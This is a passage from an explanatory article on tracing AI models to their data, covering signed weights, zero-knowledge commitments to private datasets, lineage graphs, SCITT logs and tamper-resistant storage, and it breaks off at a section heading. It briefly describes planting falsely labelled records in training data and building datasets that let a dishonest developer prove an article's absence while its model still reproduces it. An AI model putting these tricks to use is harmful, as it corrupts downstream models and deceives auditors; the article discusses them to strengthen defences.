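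Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They could match one using only the information the publisher had disclosed, and seven after adding two missing details: the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. An honest attempt to reproduce a file can therefore produce a different hash, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. The problem looks easy to fix, because with one particular compiler setting, the two types of computer they tested produced identical weights in almost every case, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they evaluated.

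### Is signing premature or too costly?

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider three possible objections to their proposal: that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too quickly for a standard, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

In their benchmark, signing took half a second plus the time needed for hashing, which answers most of the objection about overhead. Even half a minute would hardly matter to a developer who has trained a model for weeks. Repeatedly verifying the largest models adds more time, but hashing them during the download removes much of it.

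To deal with changing tools, supporters of signing propose that model hubs adopt it first, so that nobody has to build it into every training framework. This is easier because the signature bundle doesn't depend on the model's format. IBM's warning about breaking changes shows that the critics had a point, but a publisher that waits until 2028 to start signing cannot prove what its 2026 model contained unless somebody kept a trustworthy hash.

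Signing protects users against stolen upload tokens and compromised hubs, provided the attacker cannot also sign as the publisher. It does much less against an attacker who uploads malware from their own account. Researchers have found more than a hundred such uploads on Hugging Face. The attacker can sign the malware with a genuine certificate and log it in Rekor. Users who know which publisher they want can check the signer's identity and reject the model, but the signature gives no indication of malware to users who are willing to try a model from an unknown publisher.

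## How can a private training dataset be recorded?

A signature on a model's files gives a buyer no information about the model's training data. In a second invented example, a company trains an image generator on 100 million pictures, some from public websites and some from picture agencies, and treats the full list as a trade secret. A photographer suspects that the list includes her picture of a heron. The company wants to prove to her whether it does, without showing her anything else. She wants to be sure the company hasn't changed the list since she complained.

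Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, use the term "membership access" for a service that tells people whether an item they submit is in a dataset. They argue that copyright owners and private individuals need it, but they found no current policy that required it. Laws such as California's AB 2013 ask for descriptions of datasets instead. Shen and colleagues add that checking the service's answer normally requires access to the training data, which the company wants to avoid giving.

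### From one hash to a tree

The company could pack all its pictures into one file, hash the file and publish the hash. If it later gives the whole collection to a court, the court can confirm that nothing has changed. But to prove to the photographer that the hash does or doesn't cover her heron picture, the company would have to send her all 100 million pictures, because she could only check by hashing the entire dataset.

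A Merkle tree with one leaf per picture allows a small proof that a given picture is in the dataset. For 100 million pictures, the proof takes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. A leaf can also cover facts about the item. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) hashes each sample's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a hash that records how the developer prepared the example.

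With an ordinary Merkle tree, the company still can't prove that the heron is absent without showing that every leaf is something else.

### Two ways a tree leaks

Every inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring leaf. If that is a plain hash of a picture, anyone who receives the proof can hash pictures from the web and look for a match. In this way, a rival might discover that the company used a particular agency's catalogue.

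The company can prevent this by hashing each picture D together with a long random value r, which it keeps secret. A rival who guesses the right picture cannot confirm the guess without r. The leaf H(D, r) is then a commitment. According to *ZKPROV* (2025), a commitment is normally hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the value inside, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly change that value later. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the random value makes this commitment hiding and the hash function's collision resistance makes it binding.

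The other leak comes from proving that a picture is absent. The company could sort its pictures by title and show the photographer that leaf 41 is "hawk" and leaf 42 is "horse", which leaves no room for "heron". She would then know that the company has those two pictures. Sorting by hash would hide the titles, but she could hash any other picture and know it was absent too if its hash fell between the two neighbouring hashes she was shown. With enough queries, she could learn all the hashes and test any picture on her own computer.

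Random values in the leaves don't solve this second problem. The order has to depend on the pictures themselves, or nobody could say where a missing picture should have been.

### A secret place for every picture

Meiklejohn and colleagues deal with both leaks with a zero-knowledge set. *zkSBOM* (2026), which applies the same idea to software bills of materials, defines this as a commitment that lets a set's owner prove whether any item is in the set without revealing anything else, including the set's size.

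The main component is a verifiable random function (VRF), which works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The Internet Research Task Force's *RFC 9381* lists protection against guessing as a key application.

In the version that Meiklejohn and colleagues use, the company picks a secret number k and publishes K = g<sup>k</sup>. Here g is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from g<sup>k</sup> to k. H<sub>1</sub> is a hash function whose results are elements of the group, and H<sub>2</sub> is one whose results are numbers. For a picture D, the company computes

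```
y      =  H1(D)^k
place  =  H(y)
```

To prove that y is correct without revealing k, it picks a fresh random number u and computes

```
s  =  H2(D, g^u, H1(D)^u)
t  =  u − k·s
```

It sends the photographer y, s and t, and she checks that

```
s  =  H2(D, g^t · K^s, H1(D)^t · y^s)
```

The check works because g<sup>t</sup> · K<sup>s</sup> = g<sup>u−ks</sup> · g<sup>ks</sup> = g<sup>u</sup>, and the k cancels in the same way in the last term. If the company had used a different secret number for y, the last term would not cancel and the check would fail. The company can therefore prove exactly one place for each picture, and that place looks random to anyone without k.

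To commit to the dataset, the company stores H(D, r) at each picture's place, builds a Merkle tree over the places, and publishes the root together with K. With 256-bit places nearly all of them are empty, so the tree leaves out the empty branches. A dataset of four pictures with four-bit places might look like this:

```
                root
            /          \
          0...          1...
         /    \        /    \
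      0010   0111   1011   1110
```

Each node's hash covers its own label and its children's labels and hashes. This prevents the company from misstating where a branch leads.

### An included picture and an absent one

Suppose the heron's place is 1011. The company sends the photographer this place with its VRF proof, the leaf at 1110 and the node "0...". It also reveals the random value r for the heron's leaf. Her software goes through four steps:

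1. It checks the VRF proof, which confirms that the heron belongs at 1011.
2. It hashes her picture together with r to get the leaf.
3. It combines this leaf with the one at 1110 to get the node "1...".
4. It combines that node with "0..." and compares the result with the published root.

If the two roots match, her exact file is in the committed dataset. She has also seen the leaf at 1110, but she can't tell which picture it belongs to because she doesn't know the company's secret key or that leaf's random value.

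She then asks about a picture of an owl, whose place is 1000. The company proves this place with the VRF and sends the node "1...", the labels and hashes of its two children, and the node "0...". Her software recomputes the root as before, then checks for a leaf at 1000. Such a leaf would be below the node "1...", but that node's children are the leaves 1011 and 1110. If the company had stored a leaf at 1000, the tree would contain another node, "10...", to separate it from 1011. The place is therefore empty, and the picture is not in the committed dataset.

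The photographer can still learn a little about the other pictures. Proofs get longer as a dataset grows, so she could roughly estimate its size. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore promise privacy only up to a defined amount of leakage.

She also depends on the company's cooperation. Only the company can compute places, which stops outsiders from secretly testing millions of pictures but also lets the company ignore any question whose honest answer would be "yes". A regulator or court could require it to answer. To be able to answer, the company has to keep the secret key and all the random values for as long as anyone might ask.

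### What it costs

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed these operations for 1,000 to 100 million entries, using code from Parakeet, a system developed for WhatsApp. Building the commitment took 96 seconds for 100 million entries. Producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds, so a company could answer more than 10,000 questions a second.

That is about a million entries per second. At that rate, the small firm's 200,000 referral letters would take a fraction of a second. The test stopped at 100 million entries because it kept the whole tree in memory. Meiklejohn and colleagues expect that a version using disk storage could handle billions or tens of billions, but they did not test one. For large pictures, reading the files would probably take longer than building the tree.

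An entry can be a single item or a whole dataset. Committing to whole datasets takes less work, but the company could then prove only that it never used a particular collection, and could not answer the photographer. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can commit to just the data they add, perhaps a few hundred images. The developer could then show that they added no disputed pictures, while the original model's maker would have to answer questions about that model.

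### A resized heron is a different picture

Suppose the photographer's original is 6,000 pixels wide and the company downloaded a smaller copy from a news site. The two files have different hashes and therefore different places in the record, so the company can correctly prove that her original is absent even though its model learned from the copy.

Shen and colleagues call this dependence on exactness a key drawback of cryptographic methods and suggest it may limit them mainly to data with only one form, such as metadata and the times of training runs. That seems too pessimistic for files that people pass on unchanged, such as a vendor's numbered dataset releases. The photographer can also submit every copy of the heron she finds online. The company could help by converting all pictures to a standard size and format before hashing them, although a slight crop would still prevent a match.

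Text has the same problem. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model, which could still finish about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the passages that could still be finished had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as counting sequences.

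Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit this. They built training sets that shared no long run of words with a chosen text, and fine-tuned models on them until the models reproduced the text. This worked for all six texts they tried. A dishonest developer could commit to such a dataset, prove that a newspaper article is not in it, and still sell a model that reproduces the article.

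A proof of absence therefore cannot settle a copyright dispute. A proof of inclusion is more useful to the photographer because it shows that the company put her exact file in its dataset. A court would still have to decide whether training on it was lawful.

### Committing before training starts

If the company builds its commitment only after the photographer complains, it can leave out the heron photo, and all its later proofs will still be valid, including the proof that the photo is absent. Registering the commitment in a public log before training starts forces the company to decide what to include before it knows who will complain. Haber and Stornetta made the same argument for time-stamping all of a company's documents when it creates them.

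The log entry has to include the public key K as well as the root. Otherwise the company could later choose a new key that assigns the heron to an empty place. Both values are short and reveal none of the pictures. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest storing the commitment in an AIBOM that the developer publishes with the model. This happens after training, so the AIBOM should also include the log's earlier receipt.

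A company could register two commitments for the same training run, one to a dataset that includes a particular item and one to a dataset that omits it, and later cite whichever suits it. To prevent this, each entry should name the training run it belongs to, and anyone who finds two entries for one run should ask for an explanation.

Committing early also helps an honest developer. In the design from *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training software checks the dataset against the signed root before loading any data, and stops if they don't match. *OVIG* (2026) covers training that a model's owner hires someone else to do. The owner first publishes the training rules and the roots of the dataset and starting model on a blockchain. The contractor and a committee of checkers can then work out in advance which data each training step should use.

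Even an early commitment shows only what the company intended to use. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that the proofs are meaningful only with separate evidence that the commitment matches the data the company trained on.

For a model whose developer never made a commitment, an outsider has to rely on statistical evidence. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a test based on the probabilities a model assigns to the least predictable words in a text. The developer can prove that it ran the test correctly without revealing the model. However, a high score only suggests that the text was in the training data.

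### Datasets that change

The zero-knowledge set that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe is fixed in advance, and adding one picture changes the root. The simplest way to handle updates is to treat each version of a dataset as a new dataset with its own log entry, and to name the version in the training configuration. Committing to 100 million entries takes 96 seconds, so even a daily commitment would be practical. The company should use a new secret key each time, because a picture would keep its place under the same key, and anyone who collected proofs from several versions could see which places had been filled or emptied.

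Directories of users' public keys, such as WhatsApp's, change often. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft IETF standard for such directories, specifies a single tree that holds a commitment to each version of each entry. Whenever the tree changes, the operator adds the new root and the time to a log. A dataset could use the same structure, with an entry for each picture or letter instead of each user. The standard is not finished, and its latest draft was published on 2 November.

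Medical datasets also grow constantly as new patients arrive. *ZKPROV* therefore uses commitments that let a developer prove the inclusion of many records at once, so a regulator with questions about 500 referral letters would not need 500 separate proofs.

Some developers never have a finished dataset, because they select and mix data while training is running. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records this stream of data as the model trains on it. The software hashes each batch and adds the result to a signed hash chain. It also computes a short hash for every run of, say, 32 tokens, so that people can look up a fragment of a document. This eases the exact-match problem for text, because rewording one sentence changes only the runs that overlap it, and the rest of the document still matches.

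In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, split across two GPUs, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These figures include rerunning a random 1% of the training steps to catch cheating. Commercial models are often far larger, so the overhead at their scale is unknown.

The fragment hashes contain no secret value, so anyone with a copy of a text can look for it in the chain. Liu and Sharma use such lookups on a public website that names the known collections a model was trained on. This approach suits developers who are open about their data, but for the image company it would bring back the guessing problem.

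The image company could instead gather each day's new pictures in a separate zero-knowledge set, log the root that evening and train on the pictures the next day. After three months of training, it would need about 90 proofs, one for each day's set, to show that the heron was absent from all the sets. Each proof takes tens of microseconds, so the company could produce them all in less than a hundredth of a second.

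## How do linked records trace a model to its sources?

A commitment applies to one dataset. To find out which models the data went into, you have to link the dataset's record to the records of everything later made from it. The linked records form a lineage graph, in which each point is an artifact and each arrow leads from an artifact to something produced with it.

A record fits into the graph if it contains the hash of what came out of a step and the hashes of everything that went in. Suppose the data vendor in the hospital example also sold the 200,000 letters to a second company, and a reseller made a compressed copy of version 1.0 for small clinics. The table shortens each hash to two characters:

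| Record | Output | Inputs | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dataset manifest | 3b (the letters) | Letters from 40 clinics | Data vendor |
| B. Training of version 1.0 | 9e | 71 (base model), 3b, c4 (script) | The firm |
| C. Training of version 1.1 | d2 | 71, 3b, c8 (new script) | The firm |
| D. Compression | 5a | 9e | Reseller |
| E. Training of a model for discharge letters | e7 | 08 (another base model), 3b, f1 (script) | Second company |
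| F. Installation | The hospital's system | 9e | The hospital |

### Backward to the data, forward to the models

One day the hospital notices that version 1.0 ranks every letter containing a certain phrase as routine. Its staff search backward for the cause:

1. They hash the model they are running and get 9e.
2. They look for a record with 9e as its output and find record B, which has 71, 3b and c4 as inputs.
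3. They look for records with those outputs. For 3b they find record A, which leads to the 40 clinics. For 71 they find nothing, because the large developer never published a record of how it trained the base model, so that branch ends there.

The vendor then discovers that somebody had planted 300 letters with false ratings among those from one clinic. Now it needs a forward search, to find every model that could have learned from them:

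1. It looks for records with 3b among their inputs. These are B, C and E, so the models 9e, d2 and e7 are affected.
2. It looks for records with any of those three among their inputs. Records D and F both use 9e, which adds the compressed copy and the hospital's system.
3. Nobody has recorded using the compressed copy for anything else, so the search is finished.

The result is four models and one installation. In general:

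```
ancestors(x)    =  the inputs of x, plus the ancestors of each input
descendants(x)  =  everything that has x as an input,
                   plus the descendants of each of those
```

The forward search produces a list of models to test. A model on the list may not have the planted behaviour, since later training can weaken it.

A backward search is easier because each record contains the hashes to look for next. A forward search has to cover everybody's records, including those of companies the vendor has never heard of. If the second company keeps record E on its own server, nobody outside will find it.

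### What one broken link costs

If the firm had never written record B, both searches would be incomplete, even though the reseller and the hospital had kept perfect records. The hospital's search would end at 9e, before it reached the letters. The vendor's forward search would find version 1.1 and the second company's model, but miss version 1.0, the compressed copy and the hospital.

Linking by name alone causes a similar problem. Suppose record B had "referral letters, latest release" in place of 3b. The vendor has sold three releases under that name, and only one contains the planted letters. A search for 3b would miss record B, while a search for the name would return it along with every model trained on the two clean releases. Somebody would then have to work out which release was the latest when each model was trained.

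Customers who use a model over the internet can often identify it only by name. The provider can replace the model under that name at any time, and customers cannot hash the weights because they never receive them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. An application's record that listed "GPT-4" as an input would have been the same before and after the drop.

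Two records of the same data may contain different hashes. If the vendor hashes a compressed archive and the firm hashes the unpacked files, a search for one hash will not find the other. The same happens when one party hashes a large file in chunks and another hashes it whole. The parties therefore need to agree on what they hash and how.

### Registering a record under SCITT

The six records in the table have five authors. A searcher needs a common place to find them and some assurance that nobody has rewritten them. RFC 9943, an internet standard by Birkholz and colleagues published in March 2026, defines an architecture for this called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It extends Certificate Transparency from website certificates to statements about any artifact. In SCITT, the party that runs the log is called a transparency service.

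For record B, registration would go as follows:

1. **The signed statement.** The firm puts the record into an envelope with two identifiers. The issuer is whoever makes the statement, here the firm. The subject is what the statement is about, here version 1.0. The firm then signs the record and both identifiers together, so nobody can later attach the record to a different model.
2. **Submission.** The firm's software logs in to the transparency service and sends the signed statement. Somebody else may do this for the firm. The hospital could, for instance, register a statement that the firm had only sent by email.
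3. **The mandatory checks.** The service verifies the signature and confirms that the required identifiers are present. It must also be able to trace the firm's key to an authority on its list of trusted ones. If the firm uses a certificate, the service checks the whole chain from that certificate up to a root it trusts.
4. **The registration policy.** The service applies any further conditions it has set. It may have none, but it must then have a policy that says so.
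5. **The receipt.** The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
6. **The transparent statement.** The firm attaches the receipt to the signed statement. The receipt goes into a part of the envelope that the firm's signature does not cover, since the firm had to sign before the receipt existed.

The hospital can check the result without contacting the service. The standard's sample receipt is for entry 7 in a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as does the proof for the evaluation of version 1.1 in the firm's own log.

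The service has to register its policy and its list of trusted authorities in the same log. It must also give auditors enough information to repeat the checks it made for any entry. Otherwise, an operator could accept a friend's unsigned statement and later claim that the rules had allowed it.

A policy can also protect the links. The service normally treats a statement's content as opaque, so it would accept a training record that only named its inputs. But the standard allows a service to inspect particular types of content. A service for AI models could reject any training record without a hash for each input, though it could not check whether the hashes were the right ones. That rule would catch the firm's "latest release" on the day of registration, when the engineer still remembers which release it was.

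Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can refuse to register statements, or register only some of them. They advise readers to accept a statement only if it has a receipt from a service they trust. If the hospital follows this advice, every record it relies on will be in a log, but the firm can still hide a record by not registering it.

RFC 9943 defines the form of statements and receipts, but not the web requests for submitting statements and collecting receipts. The IETF's working group addressed those requests in a separate document, *SCITT Reference APIs*. Two services that follow RFC 9943 can therefore need different client software unless they also share an interface.

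### When issuers disagree

Suppose the firm registers a statement that version 1.0 recognised 96% of the urgent letters in its test set. A university hospital repeats the test, gets 81% and registers that result. Both statements pass the checks, and the log keeps both. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to readers to decide which issuers to trust. The hospital might require at least one tester from its own list to confirm the firm's figure before it installs a model.

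If the firm learns that its figure was wrong, it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. A reader who searches for that pair then finds both figures and can see which one the firm registered later. Statements appear in the log in the order the firm registered them, which may differ from the order in which it signed them.

Finding the university's result is harder because each issuer chooses its own subject identifiers. If the university used "triage model, first release" and the firm used "referral-triage-1.0", a search for the firm's identifier would miss the university's less favorable result. The standard lets issuers agree on a common subject but cannot make them do so. The hash of the weights is more reliable, provided both parties include it in their statements and the reader can search for it.

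### When the service gets only a hash

A large developer may be willing to keep a record of its training data but not to publish it. In that case, it can register only a hash of the record and show the record itself to a regulator on demand.

For everyone else, the lineage graph stops at this entry. They can see that the developer registered something about the base model on a certain date, but not which datasets the developer used, so a forward search from one of those datasets would not find the model. The service also can't apply a policy to the content.

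Birkholz and colleagues note that even if a log stores only hashes, someone who compares it with the surrounding storage systems may learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its artifacts. A competitor might deduce from this how often the company retrains its models.

### Record formats and the log

SCITT accepts any kind of content, so the parties still need common formats for the records themselves. The standard's references include four that people already use for software:

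| Format | What a record contains | Use in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | One step in a process, with its inputs and outputs | Compressing version 1.0 |
| SLSA | How and where a build produced an artifact, with levels of assurance for the build process | Training version 1.0 |
| SPDX | A list of a product's components | The firm's AIBOM |
| CycloneDX | Also a list of components, in a rival format | The same AIBOM, for customers whose tools read CycloneDX |

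These formats determine what information a record can hold. The log proves that a given issuer registered the record, whatever its format. If the firm registers an AIBOM in CycloneDX that omits the referral letters, the receipt will be valid even though the link to the letters is missing.

A merged model has several parents, and a distilled model, which developers train to imitate another, descends from both that model and the data used for the imitation. An in-toto record can list any number of input materials, and SLSA's provenance format has a field for a list of dependencies, so the hospital's version 1.0, with three inputs, would fit into either. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only products with a single parent.

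Cesarano and Monperrus are more convincing when they argue for recording decisions. They want the lineage graph to include thresholds and release criteria as separate nodes. A developer usually trains several candidates and releases the one that passes certain tests, so changing the pass mark can change which model customers receive, even if every dataset and setting stays the same. If the firm lowered its pass mark for children's letters from 90% to 65% a week before release, a record of that change would be more useful to the family's lawyer than the version number of a software library.

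The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for signing:

- At level 1, an organisation signs its artifacts, so that users can check that nobody has altered them.
- At level 2, it chains the signatures together, so that users can follow a model to the signed datasets and models it came from.
- At level 3, it publishes structured attestations, and software automatically compares them with a policy before anyone uses the model.

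A firm at level 1 can assure the hospital that version 1.0 is genuine, but neither search is possible until the firm reaches level 2. Both searches also depend on everyone else in the chain. Even at level 3, the reseller has nothing to link to if the firm signs only its weights.

### A dataset without a list of descendants

Cesarano and Monperrus call an artifact traceable if somebody can list and verify all its ancestors and descendants. They find that current AI systems fall well short of this, and describe a failed search for a dataset's descendants. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other widely used image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible,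 but no software linked the dataset to those models. Anyone who wanted a list of them had to compile it from papers and model descriptions, and could not know whether it was complete.

Ordinary software is much easier to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, keeping only those with documented use in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing these, and their own dependencies in turn, leads to 11,508 packages. Altogether the code comes to about 392 million lines. The 48 projects account for 82.6 million of these, and their dependencies account for nearly four times as many.

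These figures are too low, because the researchers did not follow the indirect dependencies of components in C and C++, or count graphics drivers and other software that a program needs only when it runs. Still, they could produce most of the count automatically, because package managers require each project to declare what it uses, while model hubs have no comparable rule for training data.

### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

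On Hugging Face, publishers can add a "base_model" tag to show which model they started from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used these tags in a large-scale forward search. They started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, followed the tags in both directions, and looked for the names in Spaces, the small public applications on Hugging Face.

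| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from GitHub repositories | 68 flagged models, in repositories that produced 185 packages |
| Parents of flagged models | 3,765 flagged models (22.2%) had a declared parent |
| Children of flagged models | 136 flagged models (0.8%) had 419 declared children |
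| Spaces | 657 flagged models (3.9%), in 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and other publishers had fine-tuned it into 24 others. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format. Hugging Face had not scanned most of them, so a user who downloaded one would probably have seen no warning, even though the original model had a warning.

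Not every hit was dangerous. The most common name belonged to a model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. A project may also mention a model without ever loading it.

The figures depend on links by name, so they can be too low or too high. Nguyen and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound because much reuse leaves no written trace. The remaining 78% of the flagged models had no declared parent, but a missing tag can mean either that the publisher trained the model from scratch or that nobody filled in the field. The counts may also include projects that mention a flagged name but pinned an older version without the unsafe file. Hashes would have settled such cases, but they found no mechanism for models like the lock files that bind the names of ordinary software packages to verified hashes.

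They also examined how developers load these models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. A program searched the files for recurring patterns of code, and none of the patterns included a check of a hash or of the model's origin. Because the search finds only common patterns, it could have missed a few developers who do check, but it shows that checking is not common practice. Default settings may be part of the reason. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets can compare files with their checksums, but does so only if the developer asks for it.

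### What "98.7% reproducible" measured

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, a "reproducibility fidelity" of 98.7%. They extended CycloneDX with fields for AI and wrote software that fills them in while a program runs. Their study was set in trusted research environments, which are closed computer systems where scientists analyse sensitive data such as patients' records.

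To test the AIBOMs, the researchers used them to rebuild the same software environment in four separate research environments, then compared the component hashes and found that 98.7% matched. The mismatches came from operating-system libraries that the program had fetched while running, which were missing from the original list. In a related audit, three of four sites rebuilt the software container bit for bit. Differences arose at sites that blocked the outside service for looking up hashes.

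This is a good result for software, because an auditor could use such an AIBOM to run an old analysis with its original libraries. But the 98.7% doesn't mean that anybody retrained a model and got the same weights, or traced a model to 98.7% of its data. The sample AIBOM, for example, identifies a cancer-prediction model by its SHA-256 hash, but the training data only by a name, a version number and an identifier. If the registry that supplied the data corrected some patients' records without changing the version, the AIBOM wouldn't show the change.

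Radanliev and colleagues highlight one figure, while a related paper, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), reports several. In its tests, 96.4% of results were identical byte for byte, 98.6% were equivalent in meaning, and the software environment matched in every case. Matching environments therefore did not guarantee identical results, and a single percentage is unclear unless the reader knows which of these it measures.

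### Apache Sourcelume

Apache Sourcelume is an open-source project that aims to record the missing links between models and data. It became a top-level Apache project in August 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). It builds on existing standards for describing datasets and adds a way to sign the descriptions and publish them in a registry.

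*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two types of record. One covers a dataset's origin, its licence and the parties that handled it. The other, introduced later, covers a model's training. It refers to the dataset records by their identifiers and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and that dataset's share of the total. In the hospital example, these two types of record would take the place of records A and B.

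The training record also has a disclosure field, which can be "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Like the "known unknown" entries proposed for AIBOMs, it shows where information is missing. A vendor searching forward would know that a base model marked "undisclosed" might contain the planted letters.

Nierbeck and Goodyear tried the dataset format on a public Danish collection, DFM Mímir, describing each of its datasets from tables in its makers' report. They demonstrated the training record with a small sample model. Both are favourable cases, since the makers knew their sources and had no reason to hide them. A commercial developer may have trade secrets to protect, or licences that forbid it to name a supplier. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that such companies will publish their lineage voluntarily. They suggest attestations that reveal as little as possible, backed by contracts or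 regulation.

Sourcelume's developers aim to publish producers' claims about licences in a common form at a stable address, so that other people can compare and check them. The developers do not decide whether the claims are true. The address lets the hospital find the dataset's record again years later. To be sure it is still the record the firm relied on, the hospital also needs the record's hash, or a receipt from the time of training.

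## Which kind of storage should hold the records?

A data vendor can trace a faulty dataset forward only if the records of every later step still exist when it starts looking. Organisations can keep them in write-once object storage, a ledger database, a transparency log made of static files, or a blockchain. All of these can handle the volume that most AI developers produce, so the choice depends more on whom the people reading the records must trust and what happens if that party cheats or closes down.

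### A small log and a large store

Suppose a mid-sized AI developer makes 10,000 records a day, mostly from automated training runs and tests, and each record takes up 2 KB. In a year that comes to

```
10,000 records × 2 KB × 365 days  =  7.3 GB
```

Ten years of these records would fit on a memory stick. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate-log monitoring service MerkleMap, quotes an Amazon database price of $0.115 per gigabyte per month, so storing 7.3 GB for a year would cost about $10.

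Weights and datasets are far bigger than these records. The hospital's 14 GB model takes up as much space as almost two years of records, and Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 GB, takes up as much as 312 years of them. Developers therefore usually log only the hashes of weights and datasets and keep the files in a separate bulk store.

If the bulk store loses a file, the hash cannot restore it, because the hash has only 256 bits and a 14 GB file has about 112 billion. Retraining the model from the same records would not normally help either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that most training involves some randomness, so a second run is unlikely to produce exactly the same weights.

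The hash makes any surviving copy useful. If the small firm loses version 1.0, it can ask the hospital or even a stranger for the file and check its hash against the log. It should still keep at least two copies of important files, in places where no single person can delete both.

### Write-once object storage

Object storage is a cloud service that keeps whole files, called objects, in containers called buckets. With a write-once setting, the service rejects any request to overwrite or delete a file before a set date. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls this setting Object Lock in its storage service S3. Each lock protects one version of a file. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

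- **Governance mode** stops most users from deleting a locked version. A user with a special permission can still do so by adding an instruction to bypass the lock. The S3 web console adds this instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can remove a locked file with what looks like an ordinary deletion.
- **Compliance mode** stops everyone, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can shorten the retention period, though they can extend it. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account.

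In compliance mode, the small firm's engineer could not remove the poor evaluation result before the trial. The firm's owner could still close the account, which would destroy the result and everything else in it. That would be hard to hide, but a firm going bankrupt might do it just to save money. A copy in an account owned by the hospital or an auditor would survive.

The lock also doesn't stop the firm from uploading a better result under the same file name. S3 then keeps both versions, but anyone who asks for the file by name alone gets the newer one. An ordinary request to delete a locked file appears to succeed, because S3 adds a "delete marker" that hides the locked version without removing it. An investigator therefore has to ask for every version of a file, including those hidden by delete markers.

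Someone outside the firm cannot verify any of this independently. S3 doesn't publish a signed root for the contents of a bucket, so a downloaded record comes with no proof of how long the firm has had it or whether other records are missing. The regulator would need access to the firm's account and would have to trust AWS to show its contents correctly. The firm could also keep two buckets and show the regulator only one. The consultancy Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under US rules on financial records. Its assessment can help a company choose a service, but it isn't evidence about a particular file.

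### Databases that hash every change

A ledger database stores records in searchable tables and hashes every change to them. Its main practical advantage is that the data vendor could use an ordinary query to find all models trained on a given dataset. With locked files or a transparency log, somebody would have to build a separate index first.

The ledger feature of Microsoft's Azure SQL puts the rows that a transaction changes into a Merkle tree. It then groups transactions into blocks and links each block to the one before it using the previous block's hash. Users can choose an append-only table, which accepts only new rows, or an updatable one, which keeps the old values in a history table when someone changes or deletes a row.

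These rules apply to people who go through the database software. An administrator who controls the computer can edit the database files directly, and Microsoft says the feature cannot prevent this. The feature can only detect the change afterward, by comparing the tables with a digest saved earlier, which is the hash of the latest block at that time. If the administrator can also change the digest, the comparison is worthless. Microsoft therefore lets customers send a new digest every 30 seconds to write-once storage or to Azure Confidential Ledger, a separate service. At 10,000 records a day, each digest would cover three or four new records.

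Somebody also has to run the comparison. According to Microsoft, many customers set up ledger tables but skip this step, so they would not notice tampering.

Programs that use Codenotary's database, *immudb*, verify proofs for the data they read, so they don't have to trust the server, provided they have stored an earlier root. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, has a tool that uses immudb to manage software bills of materials. Codenotary reports 1.2 to 1.8 million new entries per second on a computer with four processor cores. That test ran the database inside the same program that wrote the data, so a server that receives records over a network would be slower. Codenotary publishes immudb under the Business Source License, which can restrict some commercial uses.

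Azure Confidential Ledger is for customers who worry about their own administrators or the cloud company. It keeps each ledger on at least three computers, inside enclaves, which are areas of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Customers can check that the enclaves are genuine before sending data, and they get a receipt for every entry. Microsoft says not even its own staff are "above" the ledger, although customers still must trust the chip maker and the software inside the enclaves. The standard limit is 1,800 new entries per second, enough to write the example developer's daily records in about six seconds.

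An administrator can permanently delete an entire Azure Confidential Ledger, even though they cannot change any entry in it. The records therefore need a copy that belongs to someone else, as they would in a locked bucket.

### What QLDB's users had to rebuild

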